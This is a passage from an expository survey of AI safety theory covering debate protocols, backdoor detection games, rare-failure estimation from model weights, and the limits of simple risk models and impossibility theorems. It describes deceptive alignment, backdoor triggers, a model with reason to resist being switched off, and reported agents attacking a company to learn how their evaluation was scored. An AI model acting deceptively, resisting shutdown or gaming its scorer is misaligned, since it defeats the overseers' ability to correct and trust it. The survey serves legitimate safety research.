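Chen and colleagues doubt debate for a different reason. It needs two systems of equal ability, one of them motivated to tell the truth, and they question whether this is realistic. They look instead for proofs that need only one prover and still work with a human oracle. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules this out for computations in general. If the result depends on every one of many unpredictable answers from the oracle, the verifier has to check them all.

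Requiring *robustness* avoids this problem. A result is robust if changing a small fraction of the human answers cannot change it. Suppose a result survives any change to 5% of the answers. To make a false result look true, the prover must misreport more than 5% of them, so a judge who checks 60 at random finds at least one false answer about 95% of the time. The prover could still cheat by giving correct answers to the wrong questions. To prevent this, much of the protocol makes the prover prove that it asked the right ones. One version uses a constant number of rounds and is secure against provers limited to polynomial time. The number of human answers it needs is inversely proportional to the fraction of answers that can change without affecting the result, which is 5% in this example.

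Requiring robustness excludes many of the same tasks as requiring stability, including the contract that a single clause can ruin. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority view of several people. The robustness requirement lets their result tolerate a small share of human errors even if an adversary chooses where they occur, which the 2023 debate protocol does not.

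### Experiments with judges

Irving and colleagues ran the first test on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one of them had to lie about which digit it showed. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small classifier that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, it sided with the honest one on 88.9% of images. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making the liar commit to one false answer.

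Later experiments used language models and questions in ordinary English. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and human judges often went wrong because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. An adviser that chooses its own answer is a more realistic comparison. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in earlier tests with such advisers and weak language models as judges, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy, though it did help when the stronger model was wrong.

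The same paper tested human judges and found that they were less accurate overall than the language model. In one comparison, where the model was right 75% of the time, people who saw no arguments usually deferred to it and were about as accurate as people who saw arguments. An exploratory analysis found that the arguments helped when the model was wrong. Those are the cases that matter for oversight, but they have little weight in an average over all questions, and even less as models improve and make fewer mistakes.

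*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit in the setting closest to the theory, where a weak judge's verdicts serve as the reward for a stronger system. But a gain in accuracy does not show whether arguments are stable, whether training can find a good estimator, or how much a judge needs to read. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed as an open problem whether a judge can decide debates between real language models after reading as little as their theorem predicts.

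## Finding and estimating rare failures from a model's weights

A judge in a debate can respond only to what the systems write, and a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably never come up. Ordinary testing has the same limit. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A model that failed at that rate and answered a billion questions a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

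*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that n samples almost never contain a failure whose probability is far below 1/n. If n is far below 10¹⁰, the samples therefore cannot distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The difference can matter because inputs in use differ from inputs in tests. Attackers search for rare inputs that cause failures. A model might also behave well only when it detects signs that it is in training, which is called *deceptive alignment*.

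*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visiting researcher's account, gives 10⁻³⁰ as an example of the upper bound on the probability of catastrophe that a widely used system might need, and sketches how knowledge of the model's workings could establish it. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. If they are independent, the probability of all three is below 10⁻³⁰. Testing could hardly establish even one of the 10⁻¹⁰ bounds, because it would take 30 billion tests in which the condition never occurred. But the three probabilities can't simply be multiplied if the conditions share a cause.

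Researchers have turned this hope into two kinds of mathematical problem. Detection means deciding whether a model is behaving abnormally on a single input. Estimation means working out how often a model would fail.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the *trigger*. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. The models are functions from a known class that output 0 or 1.

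1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function, f*, which must differ from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender must say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs, but never sees the other function. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

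The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 at the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 at some other random input, which would remove a backdoor instead of adding one. The defender would see much the same thing in both cases, a function with one exception and an input unrelated to it, so no defence could do better than guessing.

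### Defence by learning

Christiano and colleagues prove that if the defender has unlimited computing power, the best possible defence fails with probability proportional to dε, up to a maximum of one half, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

It can't work much beyond that point. An attacker can choose d inputs on which the class produces every combination of answers, make them equally likely, and flip only the answer at the trigger. This changes the answer on 1/d of the inputs, and the new function looks like any other in the class.

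For smaller ε, the defender tries to predict what f would output at the suspicious input. Even if the function is f*, it agrees with f almost everywhere, so the outputs in a modest random sample probably all match f's. The defender makes a prediction from the sample, repeats this with new samples, and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output. With d = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁶, samples of 200,000 inputs and 2,000 repetitions keep the chance of error below 0.02%, but this takes 400 million runs of the function. With d = one million and the same ε, the bound gives no guarantee.

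The prediction method in this proof also takes exponential time. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a nearly correct function from random examples. For such a class, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues construct functions that look random except at one input, where each has a hard-coded output. No fast algorithm can learn these functions from examples, but a defender can read the function's description and check whether the suspicious input is the exception. This class is contrived, and The Alignment Project lists finding a natural one as a central open problem. Cryptographic results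 suggest that some hidden behaviour in sufficiently rich classes of program cannot be found by inspection in any feasible time.

### Defence by reading the mechanism

Decision trees show how a defender can work without learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at each step, branches on its value, and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after checking k different bits covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the inputs.

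Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 10⁻¹². The trigger ends at a leaf of depth j in the original tree and at one of depth k in the altered tree. The two trees give different answers on every input that reaches both of these leaves, and such inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of the total. For this fraction to be below ε, j + k must be at least 40, so at least one of the leaves is 20 or more questions deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%. The defender can therefore run the tree once, reject any input that takes 20 or more questions, and be right about 99.9% of the time.

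Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic* because it examines how the function computes its answer. They also describe an obstacle found by Thomas Read, who wrote a logical formula and an altered version that disagree on exactly one input. When the altered formula runs on random inputs, each of its gates still receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a defender who looks for unusual signals at individual gates finds nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare signal, but a defender would need a general way to find the right form.

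The game is meant as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is a situation in which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Christiano and colleagues concede that the analogy is flawed because chance picks the trigger in the game, whereas a deceptive model's bad behaviour would arise from its architecture and training data. The defence by learning may rely on the trigger being random. It also trains a new function on the suspect model's behaviour, and a similar training process produced the deception. A mechanistic defence might carry over better if it could identify the part of the model that detects that training has ended. A real developer would also have a record of the training, which the defender in the game lacks.

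### Does every coincidence have a reason?

A mechanistic defence can succeed only if the bad behaviour leaves some trace in the model's structure. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is a precise version of the hope that it does. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) restates the original conjecture, which concerns random reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. It considers circuits with an unusual property, which is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

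For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of cases is around 1,024. If the outputs behaved independently, the chance of having none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

According to the conjecture, a polynomial-time checker exists that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and meets two conditions:

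- If the circuit has the property, some explanation convinces the checker.
- For 99% of random circuits, no explanation does.

The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept almost 1% of all circuits, vastly more than have the property. The checker only has to detect some structure that every circuit with the property has and few random circuits have.

Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He suspects that when a random network has such a property, it may by default have it for a completely inscrutable reason. He still likes the question, because we would learn something from either answer about how well we can hope to understand networks from their weights. He and Dunbar argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect some inside AI models. The inference to AI models is uncertain, because training does not pick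 networks at random.

To ask the question about neural networks, one needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Whether this holds depends on the *activation function*, the rule that each neuron applies to its total input. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, a nonlinear activation function σ works exactly when

E[σ(z)] = 0 for a standard normal z.

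Tanh, which squashes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, meets this condition. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, does not, because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Subtracting that constant from ReLU makes it meet the condition.

The proof tracks how the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer. With ReLU, a starting correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.61 after one layer, 0.68 after two, and continues toward 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats almost all inputs alike, so there is little point in asking whether some rare input behaves differently. With the shifted ReLU, the same starting correlation falls to 0.43, then 0.36, and eventually to zero.

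This makes the conjecture meaningful for random networks but does not settle it. The argument generally requires width to grow exponentially with depth, which is not true of real deep networks, and it assumes that certain small terms stay small.

### Estimating without trusting samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now builds much of its work on the *matching sampling principle*. Its average-case form is the claim that, for any architecture and level of precision, there is a way to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights that is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation, on average over random models with that architecture. In Mike Winer's personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the purpose is to let developers estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and then train the model to lower it, even if they have never seen a catastrophic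 output.

Such an estimate must be *mechanistic*, which Winer explains as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He illustrates this with an example from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(4) = +1 because 4 = 2 × 2, and λ(8) = −1 because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

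Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, so the values of λ add up to 40. A sampling estimate divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. The mechanistic estimate assumes that λ averages zero and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. The 1,000 checks then give us no information about the other billion numbers, so we divide 40 by 2³⁰ and get about 0.00000004.

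If the assumptions are right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, while a sampling estimate from 1,000 numbers is typically off by about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is therefore about a thousand times more accurate. If the assumptions are wrong, the mechanistic estimate can be very inaccurate. For example, if a function is +1 for 60% of numbers, the true average is 0.2, but 1,000 checks would barely move the mechanistic estimate from zero.

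Mathematicians have proved that λ averages to zero in the long run, but not that its values are unrelated in the required sense. Winer holds that whenever an assumption like this fails, some further argument explains the failure, and someone could give that argument to the estimator as advice. This is close to the no-coincidence conjecture, so Aaronson's doubt applies here too.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) make the broader conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it also has the training history, or whatever process selected the weights. Their intuition is that checking blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. They acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program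 beats another from the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

### Following a distribution through the layers

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on random *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then applies an activation function. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the goal is to estimate a given network's average output over those inputs.

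Their method, *cumulant propagation*, keeps a summary of how the numbers in each layer are distributed. The summary consists of *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal distribution. The method starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and updates them one layer at a time:

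1. For weighted sums, the new cumulants follow from the old ones by a simple formula.
2. For the activation function, the method replaces the function with a series of polynomials and keeps only the most important terms.
3. At the last layer, it reports the mean.

For example, take two independent standard normal inputs and apply ReLU to each. Each result has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The next neuron doubles the first result and subtracts the second, which gives a total with mean 0.399 and variance 5 × 0.341 = 1.70. Treating this total as normal gives an average of 0.74 after another ReLU, while the exact average is 0.65. The error arises because the total is skewed, and its mean and variance do not describe that skew. Including higher cumulants would correct part of the error. In a wide random network, each total combines hundreds of terms and is usually much closer to normal, so the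 approximation improves with width.

Different neurons are only weakly correlated in a wide network, so the terms that the basic version neglects in their covariances shrink as the width grows. The corresponding terms for a neuron paired with itself do not shrink, so Wu and colleagues handle them separately. When they removed this correction and a related adjustment, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

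For a network of width n and a target error of ε, sampling takes on the order of n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version needs only on the order of n/ε² when ε is at most about 1/n. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and independent random weights. It bounds the error averaged over those weights, so it gives no guarantee for a network chosen to defeat the method.

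The experiments used random ReLU networks of width 256 and measured the method's squared error for a given number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, they beat it by a factor of about 10 to 100. With eight, the method became worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to fourth order. The theory predicts that a wider network would restore the advantage, but it is still an open question whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit. Counting operations also makes the current code look more efficient than it is, because the code spends most of its running time on steps that contribute few of them.

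The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function of a four-layer network with a test for whether a value exceeds 3, so that the average output became a small probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would need, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near two in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation has a relative error of about 1,000%, so guessing zero would be more accurate. The method outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to roughly two in a hundred million.

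One can also train a network against such an estimate, because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples, perhaps because the network being trained soon stops being random.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton had earlier studied rare events in very small trained language models, with one, two or four layers. They generated inputs by drawing each token independently, for example from the tokens common in Python code, and asked how often the model would rank a given token as the most likely next one. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about four billion inputs, and kept tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

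*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a failure has probability 10⁻⁸ and the new distribution makes each failing input a million times likelier. The failure then appears in about 1% of samples, and weighting each appearance by one millionth recovers the original probability. One version favoured individual tokens that raise the rare output's score. Another used a random walk that changes one token at a time and can find combinations of tokens that raise it. The first version did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

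*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* estimates the probability of a failure without searching for an input that causes one. It records the model's internal state just before the output for each of 65,536 inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method treats the uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be.

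Importance sampling performed best in these tests, but it has to find failures in order to count them, which is sometimes impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, but 2⁻²⁵⁶ is a good estimate of that output's probability. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train the model on them. Training against an estimate based on the model's internal states could reduce failures that no search would find.

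The ranking depends partly on how one scores the estimates. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, only 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because many estimates were zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model wouldn't have.

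*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces this penalty with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. The paper also tries a new method on the same models. The method fits a distribution to the model's internal states, draws a population from it, and keeps the states that come closest to producing the target token. It then copies these states, moves them with Langevin steps like those used to explore a network's weights, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If it keeps a tenth of the population in each of eight rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸.

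When the error measure weighted underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When it weighted underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the new method because Quadratic Logit Decomposition's estimates tend to be too high. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. For a catastrophic failure, a method that tends to overestimate seems the better choice, although Parulekar and Liu note that false alarms can waste an auditor's effort.

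The new method's worst underestimates were on strings of hexadecimal characters, where the fitted distribution had the wrong tail. Running the sampler for longer would not have helped. This is a serious weakness because the tail determines the estimate, and ordinary samples provide the least information about it.

All these experiments concern a single token, which a developer could block. The failures people worry about probably involve long answers or many actions. Parulekar and Liu describe two efforts closer to that setting. Angell and colleagues (2026) steer a model so that it gives harmful answers to a fixed prompt more often, then use importance sampling to recover the original probability. Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of tests to predict how risks grow when many more people use a model. They assume that unseen behaviour follows the pattern of the tests,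 which is the assumption the Alignment Research Center wants to avoid.

### From random networks to trained ones

That assumption is hard to avoid for the inputs themselves. The experiments above used input distributions that someone could write down, but nobody can work out from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Winer therefore accepts learning about the inputs from samples, as long as the analysis of the model stays mechanistic. He argues that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in this way. This argument is weaker for inputs from attackers, who choose them to cause harm.

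Combining sampled inputs with a calculation can give a more accurate estimate of a rare failure rate than counting failures. Suppose an input is normally distributed with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact zero, and a model fails when the input exceeds 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. With 100 samples, counting failures gives a typical relative error of about 270%. Using the samples to estimate the mean, then computing the failure rate from it, reduces the error to about 33%. The gain depends on knowing that the inputs are normally distributed, and the center has spent little time on distributions as complicated as those of real prompts.

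Winer also acknowledges that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. Besides the rule about unseen behaviour, he suggests breaking a model into simple parts that cannot jointly produce deception. Examining neurons one at a time would not be enough, because deception would lie in how they interact. Without a clear definition, some methods are already hard to classify. Quadratic Logit Decomposition, for example, works on a model's internal states but relies on patterns in a sample of them, which Winer's rule appears to forbid.

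If training can scramble a model's weights so that nobody can interpret them, an estimator that reads only the finished weights will fail. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the strong scrambling that cryptographers study, but that a looser kind is plausible. The center proposes to watch training and record each structure as it forms, but nobody has yet shown that this works. The plan also needs a mathematical definition of the outcomes it should prevent. Winer says the center has recently given very little attention to finding one.

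The largest gap is between random and trained networks. Cumulant propagation works because random weights contain no special structure, but training adds structure, and any dangerous behaviour would be part of that structure. Winer hopes to describe a trained network as a typical product of some simpler process. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. A short program therefore describes the network completely, but that program takes far too long to run. Useful advice might consist of a series of longer programs that run faster.

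*ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, an older statement from the Alignment Research Center, acknowledged that rejecting ideas on paper, as the center did, could miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. The center's current agenda depends on finding that structure. Winer writes that the center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

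## How far a result about a simple model carries to real systems

To prove a result, a theorist has to leave most of the world out of the model, and may leave out the feature that makes an AI system dangerous. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model must contain before anyone can use it to judge the argument that powerful AI would kill everyone. They take no position on whether the argument is correct.

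### Rich enough to show the danger

If Alice points a rocket straight at the Moon and expects it to land there, Bob can object that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model with a stationary Moon cannot settle their disagreement, however accurate its other details, because it leaves out the motion Bob's objection depends on. A useful model may be wrong about many things, but it has to include that motion.

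They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. They divide a typical argument for it into four premises and derive a requirement from each.

| Premise | What a model needs | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| People will specify their values imperfectly | Human concepts such as "harm" are not basic parts of the model | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
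| A wrong goal gives the AI reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | An online meeting space full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption kills people | Some outcomes represent extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| A powerful AI will get around restrictions | At least one way around them, such as copying itself or tampering with them | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

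The model must also be an honest attempt at accuracy. Chess is an accurate model of the board game but a poor model of medieval war, so nobody can count captured pieces as war deaths and then defend the model by saying it describes the board game accurately. For rigorous theory, outstanding experts must also be able to find nearly optimal strategies in the model and prove that they are nearly optimal. The real world meets every requirement except this last one, which some versions of poker do meet.

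Each requirement makes a model harder to analyse, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that meets them all may be too complicated for proofs. Experiments are hard to use instead, because they may require building the dangerous system. Extinction risk could therefore be real even if present scientific methods cannot detect it. Testing remedies raises a similar problem. In a model simple enough to analyse, ordinary RLHF may work as well as a proposed remedy, so the model gives no reason to prefer the remedy. Adding the complications that would make RLHF fail may also make the model too hard to analyse.

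This is a conjecture, and its weakest part is the requirement that someone find the best strategy, since many theorems apply to a complicated world without anyone having to do so. The quantilizer's bound, for example, holds for any measure of harm, including one that counts extinction, and its proof does not depend on how the harm comes about. But the bound can't be given a number, because nobody knows how often the base policy would cause a catastrophe. Complexity often causes trouble by making a theorem's inputs hard to measure, even when the proof is short.

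### Isolating one cause

Kovarik and colleagues also suggest splitting the question into independent parts and giving each a simple model. The rocket example shows when this works. A model that treats the Moon as a moving point leaves out its size. The Moon travels about one kilometre a second, so it moves some 260,000 kilometres during a three-day flight. Its radius is only about 1,700 kilometres, so the omission makes no difference to Bob's argument. But a rocket that arrived within 28 minutes would hit the Moon, and the simple model would wrongly predict a miss. Whether an omission matters depends on the case, and one can often check with a rough calculation like this one.

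How far a result carries also depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A single example, however artificial, refutes a claim that a safeguard always works. The heavy-tailed rewards that defeat a KL penalty refute such a claim about the penalty, even if no real reward model has such a tail. But a guarantee for a real system requires showing that the system meets the model's assumptions.

Studying a mechanism in isolation works well when it can cause harm on its own, as when an objective omits something people value or small errors build up over a long text. It works less well when the harm requires two mechanisms that theorists usually put in separate models. The content recommender could still gain reward after its owners should stop it, so it has a reason to prevent them from stopping it. The incomplete-objective model gives it no way to do that. The off-switch game does include such an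 action, but its machine is trying to maximise V, so neither model shows what a machine with a bad proxy would do about its switch. Most such models also assume that the system cannot reach the scorer, and recent evidence casts doubt on that assumption. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored.

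Some interactions fit into a small model. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Ensign and colleagues on software that decides where to send police. Suppose two districts each have ten crimes a day, and a city sends all its officers to whichever district has more recorded crime. If the first district starts with 11 recorded crimes and the second with 10, the first gets every patrol, and after 30 days it has 311 recorded crimes while the second still has 10. Each entry is accurate, but the first district now looks far more dangerous than the second. The model needs only two numbers because the whole effect comes from the feedback loop between the software and its data.

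Simplified models cannot represent dangers that depend on inventions nobody has thought of. A theorist can build in a surprise, for example by hiding one of the model's rules from whoever designs the agent. But the theorist still wrote that rule, so the model cannot show which surprises will occur in the real world.

### What impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers reach the opposite kind of conclusion, that nobody can make advanced AI reliably safe. The theorems behind this usually show that for every method there is a system on which it fails. This is weaker than showing that there is one system on which every method fails, and it doesn't establish whether any method works on the systems people want to build.

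In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims that alignment through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of good behaviour, but that teaching those rules would require examples only a full list could supply. Yao then presents five mathematical "pillars of impossibility", but later describes the results as "not a declaration of impossibility" and proposes limiting what AI can do, accepting some risk, or finding approaches that do not rely on checking behaviour.

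The contradiction is only apparent, because people can often recognise a harmful reply without being able to list every harmful reply. Learners can also generalise from examples. The earlier braking rule covers infinitely many distances, but a modest number of random examples is enough to learn it nearly perfectly because its VC dimension is only 1. Values are much harder to learn than a braking distance, but the difference is one of degree.

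Yao's soundest argument is about the difficulty of checking that a system is safe. It uses the same kind of reduction as the hardness result for neural networks that Aaronson cites. Yao translates a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a system that is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. The proof covers perfect safety and any permitted error rate below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao concludes that checking any sufficiently complex system is intractable at the error rate society will demand, which the paper puts at one in a billion.

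The proof covers an error tolerance of one in a billion only for systems with 29 input bits or fewer, because 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of input bits, falls below one in a billion at m = 30. A system that small has at most 537 million possible inputs, so a computer could try them all. For larger systems, three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, regardless of m. That would be expensive for a large model, and it would not protect against an attacker who chooses the inputs. Yao replies to such objections that a capable AI will itself search for rare failures. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input, but it does not show that trained networks resemble the formulas that make checking hard.

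The geometric part of Yao's argument is wrong. Yao claims that the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, so a random setting would have no chance of being safe. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights, but then asserts that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below the required level. Continuity rules this out whenever the margin is above that level. For example, suppose a network multiplies inputs between 0 and 1 by a single weight, and outputs above 1 are unsafe. Every weight from 0 to 0.9 keeps the output at least 0.1 below the limit. Yao's own simulation is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Of 50,000 random policies, 0.372%, or about 186, met the safety threshold, where a set of measure zero should have produced none. The theorem meant to extend results about perfect safety to small error rates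 has a separate flaw, because its proof treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one.

Another argument is based on the number of possible functions. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign a yes or no to every ten-bit input, so if only one of them is safe, a random choice has about one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of finding it. But engineers can build a circuit that adds two five-bit numbers, even though each digit of the answer is also one function out of 2¹⁰²⁴, because they do not choose circuits at random. Training does not choose networks at random either. Yao offers only a verbal sketch to support the claim that training for capability generally works against safety.

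Großmann makes a more careful case and proves no new theorem. He first claims that alignment has no well-defined target, because values differ between people and change over time, partly because of AI. This fairly challenges every model that treats V as a fixed function. If a recommender changes its users' tastes until they like what it shows them, someone has to decide whether the old tastes or the new ones define V. The difficulty matters less for outcomes such as mass death, which nearly everyone ranks near the bottom. Großmann answers that nobody can identify every route to catastrophe in advance, but that is a problem of prediction rather than of defining the target.

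His second claim is that alignment cannot be solved even with a fixed target. His evidence includes proofs that checking general programs or networks is hard or impossible, and experiments in which particular training methods and monitors failed. He accepts that the proofs concern the worst case and do not rule out success with restricted systems. The proofs support the conclusion that no general procedure can certify every AI system, but not the broader claim that nobody can reliably build a safe one, because building a safe system can be much easier than checking an arbitrary one.

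The third claim, that aligned systems can still produce a bad society, needs much less evidence, because one example proves it. Suppose an assistant that floods an office with applications gains its own user 2 points and loses the only other user 3. Each assistant does better for its user by flooding, whatever the other does, so both flood and each user ends up with −1 instead of 0. Großmann concedes that none of the experiments he cites began with perfectly aligned agents, so they do not show how often this happens. His advice to keep monitoring the effects of AI and to make institutions more resilient is reasonable even if his second claim is too strong.

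### Choosing which system to build

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, draw a hopeful conclusion from an impossibility theorem. Like Nayebi, they show that no program can decide, for every AI system, whether it will always behave acceptably. If such a checker existed, someone could build a system that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong. But a designer who wants a system that people can check has no reason to build one like this.

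One example is a network that reports how confident it is that a picture shows a cat. The answer should lie between 0 and 1, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Testing every picture is impractical, since even 784 black-and-white pixels allow about 10²³⁶ of them. The designer can instead add a final step that changes any number below 0 to 0 and any number above 1 to 1. The output then stays in range for every picture and every setting of the weights, provided the network always finishes its calculation. The theorem about arbitrary systems is still true, but it no longer matters to this designer.

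Melo and colleagues extend the idea to any requirement that a program can test. A *judge function* checks each output and replaces a bad one with an output known to be acceptable. Both the network and the judge must finish in a limited number of steps. An earlier version of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), warns that a guarantee of finishing makes it possible to decide whether a system is aligned, but does not make the system aligned.

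Someone still has to write the judge function, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice. The function's score, a number between 0 and 1, can still be wrong in the cat example. Großmann also cites proofs that, for some language models, no outside filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in a feasible time.

Designers also have less choice than this example suggests. They choose the architecture, the data and any final filter, but training determines the weights. A guarantee that holds for all weights, like the one for the cat detector, is therefore more useful than one that depends on what the network has learned. Competition further limits what designers can choose. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that a provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use, and that the formal definition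 of safety may be too narrow to exclude some catastrophes. As an extreme case, they consider a proposal to build only AI as capable as that of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the proposal because stronger systems are so valuable.

### Four tests for a useful model

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. For a simple model, four questions do most of this work:

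- Can anyone measure whether its assumptions hold?
- Does its conclusion survive small changes to them?
- Does it predict something that its author did not build in?
- Can one tell from it when the failure will not occur?

The theory of heavy-tailed rewards describes a failure, while the theory of learning from a mentor offers a protection.

The reward theory is easier to test by measurement than the mentor theory. Anyone with a reward model can score thousands of outputs and examine the tail of the distribution, as Kwa and colleagues did, although a sample cannot rule out a rare and enormous error. The mentor theory assumes that the mentor's action in one situation adds little risk in a similar one. This is harder to check because nobody observes how likely a catastrophe was in either situation. The mentor's reliability is easier to measure, but this requires a long record without disasters.

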